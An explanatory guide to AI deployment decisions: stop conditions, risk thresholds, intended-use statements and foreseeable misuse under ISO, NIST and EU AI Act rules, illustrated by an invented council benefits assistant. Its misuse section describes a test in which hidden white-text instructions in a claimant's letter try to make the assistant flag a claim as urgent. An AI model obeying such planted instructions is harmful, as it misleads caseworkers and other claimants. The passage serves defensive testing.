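# Deciding whether an AI system may be deployed: intended use, foreseeable misuse and stop conditions

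## What is a stop condition, and what does it decide?

A stop condition is a finding that an organisation has decided in advance will halt the deployment of an AI system, either permanently or until someone resolves the problem. Organisations can write these conditions before a system goes into use, along with a statement of its intended use and likely misuse. A company buying a customer-service chatbot can do this, as can a hospital, a government department or a laboratory that releases general-purpose models. The idea is older than modern AI, as makers of medical devices have long worked under a standard that requires them to state which risks they will accept.

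In an invented case, a local council wants an AI assistant for its benefits office. The assistant would read each claim, write a short summary for the caseworker and flag claims that look urgent, such as one from a family about to lose its home. A software company builds the assistant and supplies it under its own name, which makes the company the provider. The council is the deployer because it uses the assistant in its own work. The claimants have neither role, but most of the possible harm would fall on them.

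Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in a week and 50 of them are urgent. In a trial, the assistant fails to flag five of the 50. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the council also needs to know what happens to an urgent claim that nobody flags. If it waits in the ordinary queue for three weeks, a tenant may lose their home. A false alarm takes a caseworker a few minutes. As a safeguard, the council has a caseworker skim every unflagged claim on the day it arrives, and in the trial this catches four of the five. One urgent claim a week is still missed. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

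Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. The council's managers might decide that they can bear one missed urgent claim in every hundred, or about one a fortnight. Written down as a level at which a measured quantity changes what the council may do, that decision is a threshold: 1 per cent of urgent claims missed after the caseworker's skim. Attach a consequence and the council has a stop condition. Above 1 per cent, the assistant does not go live. The trial gave one in 50, or 2 per cent, so it stays off. (Fifty claims are far too few to measure such a rate with confidence; the figures only illustrate the terms.)

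Some thresholds don't take a system out of use. For example, the council could set another threshold, at 0.5 per cent, that requires the provider to investigate while the assistant stays in use.

### Four kinds of stop condition

Stop conditions differ in the sort of finding that triggers them:

- A forbidden use: the council will not let the assistant reject a claim, however accurate it is.
- A measured failure rate: the assistant stays off if more than 1 per cent of urgent claims go unnoticed after the skim.
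- A dangerous capability: the developer of the general-purpose model underneath the assistant holds the model back if it can break into well-defended computer networks unaided.
- A missing safeguard or document: nobody switches the assistant on until the council has finished its impact assessment, a documented study of whom the system may affect and how.

Reviewers can identify a forbidden use by reading the proposal, and a good test score does not lift the ban. Failure rates and capabilities must be measured. A failure-rate condition stops a system that does its job too badly, while a capability condition stops a model that does something too well. A missing document is the easiest problem to establish and the easiest to fix formally, because an impact assessment can be complete and still be poor.

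Different organisations are also responsible for different conditions. The council has neither the staff nor the access to find out whether a model can attack computer networks, so capability thresholds are mostly left to model developers. The provider does not know how long an unflagged claim waits in this council's queue. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers often lack information about how customers may use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not see.

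### What a release review can decide

At a release review, the people responsible compare the evidence with the stop conditions and choose one of four options. The council can proceed and use the assistant for every claim. It can proceed with restrictions, for instance by keeping the summaries and switching off the urgency flags. It can delay until the provider has improved the assistant and a new trial gives a result under 1 per cent. Or it can abandon the project.

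What happens when a stop condition is met depends partly on the condition. A missing impact assessment normally means delay, because someone can still write it. A forbidden use means abandoning that use, though the rest of the system may still be deployed. The consequence of exceeding a failure rate is less obvious, so a well-written condition specifies it. If the condition says only "The assistant does not go live", the council's staff are left to argue over whether the summaries, which nobody found fault with, may go live without the flags. If the review approves the system despite an unmet requirement, the council should record the decision as a waiver.

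Risk managers often use another list of responses, which in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a high-priority risk. Three of these correspond fairly well to deployment decisions: accepting a risk means proceeding, avoiding it means abandoning the use, and mitigating it means restricting the use or delaying it while someone builds a safeguard. Transferring the risk fits badly. The council can insure itself against legal claims or shift liability to the provider by contract, but neither helps the tenant whose claim sat in the queue. A stop condition about harm to claimants should not count as satisfied because someone else will pay the council's costs.

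Stop conditions determine when a system must not be deployed. Even if a review finds that none has been triggered, the case for deployment needs its own evidence. The assistant, for example, might miss almost nothing and still save no time, because caseworkers reread every claim anyway. NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook of suggested actions, advises organisations to weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits and warns that AI may not be the right solution to the task.

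### From medical devices to AI

Much of this vocabulary comes from product safety. The International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2000), the first edition of ISO 14971, defines risk and residual risk in terms close to those now common in AI. It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", which means that someone must decide which risks are unacceptable before anyone can call a device safe.

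ISO turned the definition into a procedure. The manufacturer describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each. It then judges whether each risk is acceptable, adds protective measures where necessary, and judges the remaining risk, first risk by risk and then for the device as a whole. The manufacturer must include the criteria for these judgements in its risk management plan. ISO left it to the manufacturer to set acceptable levels of risk, though it remarked in a note that the criteria "will do much to determine the ultimate effectiveness" of the process.

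The third edition of ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) tightened the procedure but did not set numerical limits for acceptable risk. Manufacturers must now establish objective criteria. Their plan must also say how they will evaluate the overall residual risk and what would make it acceptable, and they must review how they carried out the plan before commercial distribution. The criteria for overall residual risk may differ from those for individual risks. This matters for the council too, because missed urgent claims, summaries that leave out a disability and leaks of personal records could each stay within their own limits and still add up to more risk than the council should accept.

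However, a criterion under this standard is less binding than a stop condition, because a device can miss it and still reach patients. According to *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices*, a review of standards and guidance, manufacturers can either reduce risks to an acceptable level or accept them based on a benefit-risk analysis, and must modify the device if the benefits do not justify the risks. Accepting a risk this way is defensible when the patient who bears it also gets the treatment. The council has a weaker case for doing so, because it gets most of the saving in staff time, while claimants bear the consequences of missed flags and cannot take their claims to another office.

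*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. It finds that in those industries government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it. The US nuclear regulator, for example, wants operators to show a risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. Britain relies less on fixed numbers, and its operators must show that reducing the risk further would cost disproportionately more than the reduction is worth. AI, according to the paper, depends mainly on self-governance by the companies, with loosely defined triggers and responses, though legislation now covers part of the field.

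NIST's AI Risk Management Framework follows the medical-device pattern, in which the organisation makes the decisions that the guidance sets out. The elements of a stop condition are spread across the framework's four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under MAP 1.5, organisations determine and document their risk tolerances. Under MEASURE 2.6, they demonstrate that the system is safe and that its residual negative risk does not exceed the tolerance. Under MANAGE 1.1, they determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST also expects that once organisations have mapped the context, they will know enough to make a rougher, initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

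NIST's plainest statement about stopping is in its chapter on framing risk. If a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risks under adequate control. NIST gives three examples: a significant harm is about to happen, people are already suffering severe harm, or the system carries a risk of catastrophe. The council could use these examples to stop a disaster, but not to decide whether one missed urgent claim a week is a severe harm or a normal part of running a benefits office.

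NIST leaves that gap on purpose. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk depends heavily on the context, application and use case. Where no established guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. This reasoning has some merit, since no single miss rate could suit both a benefits office and a film-recommendation service. But NIST defines tolerance as the organisation's own readiness to bear risk, and in the council's case other people bear most of it. ISO's first edition had manufacturers judge acceptability by "the current values of society", which is vaguer but at least not limited to the manufacturer's own values.

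The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it, partly because the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction came in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the plan. The following month it released a concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure, according to the main page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. No draft of the revised text had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording stands. None of the deletions the White House ordered concerns risk tolerance or stopping, although NIST may change more than the plan asked for.

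### Why the rule comes before the results

If the council had run its trial before discussing the threshold, the provider could have pointed out that 999 of the week's 1,000 claims went through without a missed emergency, a success rate of 99.9 per cent. A caseworker could have replied that one in 50 urgent claims was missed that same week. By then the council would have signed a contract and told its staff the launch date, so it would have had a reason to prefer the provider's figure.

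In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) studied classifiers that sort cases into two groups. They weighted the two possible errors, a missed diagnosis and a false alarm, by the harm each does. When the ratio between the two risks changed by a factor of ten, the overall risk rose by as much as 196 per cent. Someone who picks the weights after seeing the results can therefore strongly influence the verdict. Haimerl and Reich stress that a device maker has to draw up its risk management plan in the initial phases of development, and they criticise the habit of addressing risk only once the model exists.

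The council may want to argue that caseworkers working alone also miss urgent claims, and it may be right. If it means to rely on that comparison, it should measure how often its caseworkers miss them before the trial and write the comparison into the stop condition, because otherwise the human error rate tends to come up only after the assistant has failed. NIST notes that a system meant to augment or replace human activity requires some baseline for comparison, and that baselines are hard to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

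The NIST framework does not require organisations to set their risk tolerance before measuring. Most users would start with Map, which covers the tolerance, but NIST lets organisations perform the functions in any order once a governance structure is in place. A council could measure first, set its tolerance just above the result and still satisfy MAP 1.5. For the tolerance to be binding, the document that contains it has to be dated before the trial.

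A stop condition fixed in advance can be changed later, since the trial might show that the 1 per cent limit was badly chosen, or reveal a harm nobody had thought of, such as summaries that consistently drop what claimants wrote about their mental health. The first edition of ISO's medical-device standard required the manufacturer to keep a record of any changes to the plan during the life of the device. The council can add a condition about mental health after the trial without reducing the protection it had promised. But if it raises the limit from 1 to 2 per cent the week after the assistant scored 2 per cent, it weakens that protection, and should have to explain the change to someone outside the project.

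Publishing a threshold early also has a drawback, because it gives the provider a target. NIST warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, and the council's condition is easy to game. An assistant that flags nearly every claim as urgent will miss almost no urgent claims, but its flags will be worthless to the caseworkers. The council would need to write down a second limit, on false alarms, at the same time as the first.

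## How are intended uses and foreseeable misuse written down?

Limits on missed claims and false alarms only work if everyone agrees which claims the assistant should read and what caseworkers should do with its output. Before the trial, the council therefore needs a written description of the intended use and a list of the ways people are likely to depart from it.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Recital 65* uses both terms to explain how providers of high-risk systems should manage risk. "High-risk" is the Act's category for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, which must meet extra requirements. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that "is intended by the provider, including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and any sales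 or promotional material. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from this purpose, but that one could expect from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

Sales material counts, so a provider cannot rely on a cautious manual alone if it promises more on its website. The definition also lets the provider decide the purpose. If the instructions for the council's assistant cover only claims in English and the council gives it claims in Polish, the council is misusing it in the Act's sense, even though nobody intends harm.

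Under the EU AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system should include any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A deployer can therefore look in the instructions for the provider's list, and should ask why if there is none. A recital to the Act limits foreseeable misuse to what results from "readily predictable human behaviour" in the setting of the particular system. Providers need not give the system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, though the recital encourages them to consider it.

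In May 2026 the European standards bodies published a draft standard for putting these rules into practice, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228. It repeats both definitions and adds in two notes that foreseeable behaviour includes that of all types of relevant users, and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. On that reading, a tired caseworker's mistakes matter as much as fraud. The reference to other AI systems, which was already in the Act, would apply if many claimants asked a chatbot to write their claims and the chatbots made every claim sound desperate. The assistant would then flag far too many claims, although no claimant had cheated and no caseworker had made a mistake. CEN-CENELEC issued the draft for comment, so its wording may change.

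### Writing a use statement

A use statement describes one use case closely enough for someone outside the project to test it. The council's might look like this:

| Element | The council's statement | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise each new claim. Flag it if the claimant may lose their home, heating or food within three weeks, the usual wait. | Whether a given claim should have had a flag |
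| Users | The benefits office's 12 caseworkers, after half a day's training | Who takes part in the trial |
| Affected people | Claimants and their households, including people who write poor English or have someone else write for them | Which claimants the sample must include |
| Data | The claim form and attachments, typed or handwritten. No other council records. | Which documents go in, and which the assistant must be unable to open |
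| Permitted actions | Write a summary in the case file. Set an urgency flag. | Whether the assistant can do anything else |
| Autonomy | A flag moves the claim up the queue without approval. Everything else waits for a caseworker. | What happens if nobody intervenes |
| Human check | A caseworker skims every unflagged claim on the day it arrives, and reads the full claim before deciding it. | Whether caseworkers do this, and what they catch |
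| Excluded uses | Rejecting or scoring claims, choosing whom to investigate for fraud, measuring staff performance | Whether anyone can use it this way |

Permitted actions are everything the assistant can do, and autonomy is how much of that it does before a person reviews it. Autonomy matters even for an action as minor as flagging a claim. If a caseworker has to confirm each flag, a false one wastes a few minutes, but if the flag reorders the queue automatically, a false one also delays other people's claims.

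The council should add a note on any software the assistant connects to. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation requirements into a checklist for hiring tools. Some items cover how a tool interacts with outside components, including other AI systems, and whether those interactions could affect how the tool works.

A human check can lower the residual risk, but it does not necessarily change the system's legal status. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as summarised in the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose or the area in which it works. A high-risk system therefore remains high-risk even with a diligent caseworker beside it.

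A vaguer statement, such as "The assistant helps staff process benefit claims faster", is true, but it lets the provider choose after the trial which claims count. In the council's trial week, 50 claims were urgent, and one slipped past both the assistant and the caseworker. Suppose ten of the 50 were handwritten, including the missed one. The provider can argue that the assistant was never meant for handwritten claims and leave those ten out. The miss rate then falls from one in 50 to none in 40, and the assistant meets the 1 per cent limit without any change to the software.

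With the full statement, the ten claims stay in because the line on data includes handwritten documents. The council might still decide to exclude handwriting, but it would then have to separate out those claims by hand every morning, and it would know this before signing the contract.

### How organisations find misuse

The method that takes the least effort is to write a short misuse scenario for each line of the use statement, saying who departs from it, why, and who gets hurt. For the line requiring a human check, the scenario might be that a caseworker with 300 claims waiting on a Friday in December stops skimming the unflagged ones because the assistant hasn't missed anything for a month.

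Project teams are not well placed to foresee misuse alone. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) spoke to people who build consumer AI products. One described getting "tunnel vision" from thinking about how they used products themselves, and another disliked assuming that users would do something bad. Interviewing future users helps with both problems. Caseworkers, for example, know which steps they skip under pressure, and will often say so if their manager is not in the room.

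Records of past incidents are another source. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly reported failures of language-model applications and classified them from the deployer's side. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and damage to reputation was the main harm to organisations. The paper also tested existing guardrails and moderation systems on these cases and found a significant gap in protection. Such collections probably favour failures that embarrassed a company in public, and are unlikely to include less visible ones, such as a tenant's claim that sat unread in a queue.

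It is harder to decide which past incidents are relevant to a new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool for this, built from 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. The first version compared a product with each incident on eight features, such as the technology, the field of application and the type of user. It combined the matches with a measure of how similar the two descriptions were, and showed the five highest-scoring incidents. After 21 people familiar with AI had tried it, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the handling of data over time. The original eight covered users but had no feature for vulnerable people affected by the product, whom a use statement can easily leave out too.

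A language model used as a judge rated the tool's suggestions above those of a generic baseline in 86.2 per cent of comparisons, and in 91.4 per cent after the additions. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of these judgements against human ones. But the relevance ratings they used to train the tool also came from a language model, so the percentages mostly measure agreement between models and don't show that the suggested incidents are the ones a product will later repeat.

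Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how it fails, can also focus on a single use. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes automated red-teaming for therapeutic chatbots and includes a study of its results dashboard with nine people, including three mental health professionals and two red-teamers. Developers among them thought it helped show where an AI fails in a therapeutic setting, and participants wanted a baseline for comparison. One red-teamer doubted at first that one AI talking to another could produce realistic tests, but was persuaded after hearing how the researchers had validated the method. Nine people's opinions of a dashboard are weak evidence that the attacks find the failures real patients would encounter.

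Language models can also propose uses and harms for people to consider. *ExploreGen* (2024) generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them into the AI Act's risk classes. In its evaluation, 12 developers and 13 compliance experts looked at uses of facial recognition and reported that many were unfamiliar. This gives some support for using a model to add to a list that a team has already made.

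Lee and colleagues ran a more rigorous test. They gave 24 AI practitioners, none of them privacy experts, a description of either a meeting assistant that summarises video calls or a feature that picks the audience for a social media post. Half worked with a language model that suggested uses, misuses and risks, and half with a written template that followed the same steps. Each participant had 25 minutes to identify three privacy risks and 15 minutes to propose remedies. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports on a six-point scale without knowing which method had produced them.

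The experts rated the language-model group's risks higher than the template group's for both relevance (5.09 against 4.06) and severity (5.46 against 4.49). Remedies scored lower in both groups, with 4.37 for the language-model group and 3.35 for the template group on how well they addressed the risks. The participants, however, found the two versions about equally useful. Since everyone had to name exactly three risks, the study cannot show how many serious ones either group overlooked. Some participants also pasted in the model's suggestions unchanged, so the experts were partly rating the model's own writing. One participant worried that less experienced colleagues would simply accept the suggestions. Another deliberately wrote down their own ideas before looking at the suggestions, which the council's staff should also do.

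Tools of this kind depend on people taking the exercise seriously, and many don't. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 29 practitioners, most of them with no special commitment to responsible AI, to look for harms in their own projects. Everyone did one task without help, then read two short stories about possible harms for a second task. A language model wrote the stories, which were either ordinary or deliberately concrete, severe and surprising. In one surprising story, a maintenance system put off repairs to a lift because only one employee, who was disabled, used it.

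Readers of the surprising stories spent 16.6 minutes on the second task, compared with 8.3 minutes for readers of the ordinary ones. They also found an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31. The groups were small, and more time and more categories do not guarantee that anyone found the harm that mattered. Still, a benefits office should look for cases like a user too rare to show up in the statistics.

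### Turning misuse into stop conditions

A list of misuses affects a release review only if each entry has a test and a consequence. The test depends on whether people trust the system too much, use it for an unintended purpose or deliberately abuse it.

Over-reliance is the hardest of these to notice, because caseworkers keep using the assistant for its intended task but stop checking it. Suppose the provider improves the assistant until it misses 4 per cent of urgent claims. To keep the final miss rate at 1 per cent, caseworkers must catch at least three-quarters of those misses. The council can test this by planting unflagged, invented urgent claims among the real ones in the first week of the trial and again in the eighth, when the novelty has worn off. Under the stop condition, the assistant would not go live if caseworkers caught fewer than 75 per cent of the planted claims in either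 week.

New uses often start as sensible ideas. The council's fraud team might notice that the summaries are a quick way to choose whom to investigate, though nobody has tested them for that. An omission that does no harm when a caseworker reads the full claim could put a family under investigation if the fraud team reads only the summary. Before launch, a tester can log in as a fraud team member and try to open a summary, then log in as a caseworker and try to export a list of flags. If either attempt succeeds, the council keeps the assistant off. Access controls will not stop a manager from using the flags to compare caseworkers' speed, so the council also needs to check after launch how people use the information they are allowed to see.

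To test for deliberate abuse, someone has to act as the attacker. A claimant could attach a letter that tells the assistant, in invisible white text, to mark the claim as urgent. Testers can submit 200 claims with various hidden instructions, and the council can decide that one success stops the launch, since wording that works would soon spread. Exaggeration needs a different rule because claimants could always exaggerate to a human caseworker. The fair test is whether the assistant is easier to fool than the staff.

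### Documentation formats and how completely people fill them in

Developers and deployers record intended use in several kinds of document. One is the model card, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019. It is a short description of a model, with sections on intended use, evaluation and limitations. Its weakness for deployment decisions is that it describes a model rather than a particular use. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same object detector can recognise pedestrians for a car or count people at a demonstration for surveillance.

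They instead proposed a card for each use, which they developed with European Commission policy experts and scientists. The card has a table for the context of use, the users, the other people affected, the normal course of events and what happens when something fails. A diagram beside the table shows who interacts with the system. The card also records the application area, the type of product and whether the system is a safety component, because these affect its risk class under the AI Act. None of the seven earlier formats they compared covered the type of product or whether the system is a safety component.

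The card's worked example is a phone app that describes the surroundings to people with impaired sight. Filling in the card showed that recognising familiar faces would place the app in a high-risk area, so a provider who wanted to avoid that would have to remove the feature. The card is weaker on misuse, which goes in an "open issues" field with everything else unresolved. In the example, that field mostly contains assurances that the app is not for sighted people and that the provider will not use the images for marketing. A tester would have trouble turning those assurances into a stop condition.

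Impact assessment templates require more information, and their length is a problem. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compares a short card with a full report. Compliance experts scored the card at 69 for usability and the report at 58, and 70 per cent of ordinary participants strongly preferred the card, though some people found it too simple for complex decisions. *LITMUS* (2026) presents software to help fill in such cards, which lists the risks of a use case and retrieves literature for and against each. The council could use a card to brief its councillors, but would still need the full assessment for the release review.

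Public evidence on how completely people fill in these documents comes mainly from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and shows that the documents are often missing or incomplete. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards and found that fewer than half of the models had one. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that 52.4 per cent of 378 sampled cards had an intended-use section, but 31 per cent of those sections were empty, so only a little over a third of the cards had anything written under the heading. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 cards and found that about 60 per cent mentioned uses outside the model's scope. Information about use appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for a deployer to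 compare two models.

The largest count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used a tool to convert the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models into machine-readable inventories. Only 16.7 per cent of the inventories listed technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but just 0.22 per cent had one that went beyond placeholder text. The field for intended use was empty in every inventory. Other researchers found intended-use sections on many model cards, so the empty fields may partly reflect how the tool reads the pages.

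Public bodies' registers have a similar weakness. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a municipal register entry for Avola, a system that automates legal rules. The entry recorded two impact assessments, one on fundamental rights and one on data protection, as "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", but omitted the findings and who took part. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) found that two German registers had no detailed fields for risk and impact assessments.

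These figures cover only public documents, and internal ones may be better. However, the internal documents that Nahar and colleagues studied at one technology organisation were not. A data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its assessment afterwards to show clients that it had complied. An assessment written after the decision cannot affect that decision, so the council should count an impact assessment as missing unless it is dated before the trial, names the people who took part and gives a finding for each listed misuse.

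### General-purpose models and changes of purpose

The provider of a general-purpose model cannot list every use, because its customers keep inventing new ones, but it can list the uses it excludes. The Commission's draft guidelines give it a strong reason to do so. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass ..." (quoted in Smith, 2026, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*). Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) also treats the description of the purpose as decisive.

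The exclusions have to be consistent across the provider's documents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this requirement may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise a wide range of uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service will have little effect if the provider advertises help with hiring on its home page. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, notes that purpose and risk class can be harder to discern for agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

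A deployer can also change a system's intended purpose. If the change makes the system high-risk, the deployer or other third party that made it takes on the legal duties of a provider, according to the summary on the European Commission's page for *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, which follows the text in force in July 2026. *Article 25* also applies these duties to a deployer or other third party that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one, but the change of purpose matters more to ordinary users.

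If the council were in the EU, it might buy an office chatbot for drafting letters, and its personnel department might then start using it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk area, so if the provider had clearly excluded that use, the council would have changed the chatbot's purpose and become a provider itself. It would then have to document a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

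If the provider had advertised the chatbot as suitable for any office task, the answer would be less clear. Under the draft guidelines, recruitment would already have been part of the intended purpose, so the council does not seem to have changed it. Yet DLA Piper reads the same draft as largely confirming that whoever determines and directs the high-risk use bears the burden. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a deployer would be unwise to rely on a vague sales page for protection.

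Many changes of purpose will not cross a legal threshold, so an organisation needs its own rule for when an approval lapses. Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit*, the US defence department's guidance on responsible AI, tells project teams to watch for unintended and novel uses after launch. It also cites a rule that an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding if its intended missions, operating environments or targets change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The council can use a less strict rule. Adding a thirteenth caseworker requires only training, but a change to the task, the affected people, the data or the degree of autonomy should send the assistant back to the release review.

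## Which uses are refused whatever the test results?

Some new purposes should be refused without a trial. The council's use statement rules out using the assistant to score claims or choose whom to investigate for fraud. That exclusion would still apply if the fraud team produced a study showing that the assistant identifies fraudulent claims with 95 per cent accuracy. Organisations and lawmakers justify such refusals in three ways: the aim is illegitimate, the harm is irreversible, or the system cannot do the task validly.

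An illegitimate aim is the easiest reason for refusal to recognise, because improving the system increases the harm. Suppose a lender wants software to find customers who are too confused to dispute a charge. More accurate software would let the lender cheat more people.

A failure-rate condition is poorly suited to irreversible harm because it accepts a few failures on the assumption that someone can put them right. The council can backdate a late payment, but a mistaken killing by an autonomous weapon is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) study how people might lose control of advanced AI systems. They rank such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, and call for policies that describe acceptable deployments. Irreversibility alone is a weak ground for refusal, since hospitals allow irreversible surgery because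 patients consent and going without may be worse. The argument is stronger when the people at risk have not consented and no trial could safely show how often the system fails.

An invalid task is harder to spot because the test results can look excellent. The fraud team's study would rely on records of past investigations. If investigators mostly looked at claimants from two housing estates, the assistant would learn to pick claimants from those estates, and it would score well for doing so on a test that used the same records. The 95 per cent would largely measure agreement with the investigators' habits. The council could reconsider if it investigated a random sample of claimants and tested the assistant on those, but no new data would justify deploying the lender's software.

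### The AI Act's ten prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans ten practices. Eight have been illegal since 2 February 2025. An amending law banned the other two from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although the same law postponed most duties for high-risk systems. All ten carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

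| Banned practice | What falls outside the ban | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive means | Cases where significant harm is not reasonably likely | Aim |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Cases where significant harm is not reasonably likely | Aim |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | Proportionate treatment in the context the data came from | Aim |
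| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime | Validity and aim |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Targeted collection | Aim |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses | Validity and aim |
| Inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data | Aim |
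| Identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement | Authorised searches for victims, serious threats or suspects in listed crimes | Aim |
| Making realistic intimate material of identifiable people | Material made with the person's explicit consent | Aim and lasting harm |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Cases with a legal defence, such as some police work | Aim and lasting harm |

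The Act does not group its bans by reason, and several have more than one. In a recital, lawmakers questioned the scientific basis of emotion recognition because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also mentioned the imbalance of power at work and in education, which helps explain why they banned the technology there but not for medical uses. None of the original eight bans has an exception for accurate systems, so a school may not use a system to read its pupils' emotions even if it is right 99 times in 100.

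The two new bans are more complicated, because general-purpose image generators can produce the forbidden material even when their providers do not want them to. AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported a ban on the systems themselves, arguing that earlier rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly dealt with how such images spread on platforms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from supplying a system intended to make this material. It also bars them from supplying one that, without significant technical modification, foreseeably and repeatably makes it, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make the material, so an accidental image does not count.

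Test results are irrelevant for an app sold to undress people in photographs without their consent, but they matter a great deal for a general image generator. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Lawmakers gave no figure for "sufficiently", so the provider still has to set its own stop condition, such as a maximum number of successes in 10,000 attempts to get round the safeguards.

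### Predicting what a person will do

The Act's ban on predicting crime from a profile covers a small part of a much wider practice. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examined systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future so that someone can make a decision about that person. One example is COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other items, chose eight consequential systems as case studies, and raised seven objections:

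- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a defendant is likely to miss a court date does not tell a judge whether jail would work better than a reminder by text message.
- Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict something else, such as arrests in place of crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately, even with a lot of data.
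- Systems perform worse for some groups, and changes to the algorithm cannot remove the causes.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems fail by their developers' own standards, because the flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise. They would treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. All four later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) with a larger group of researchers. It addresses the gap between predicting an outcome and intervening to change it.

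The usual reply is that somebody has to decide, and that people also make predictions, often bad ones. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using 758,027 arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether to release each defendant before trial, and by law they could consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

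Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using the fact that judges received cases more or less at random and differed in strictness. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because those defendants' behaviour was on record. The algorithm then chose which of them to jail until the total number jailed matched that of stricter judges, and it chose better than those judges had.

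In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released missed court. The simulated gains could also come with smaller racial disparities.

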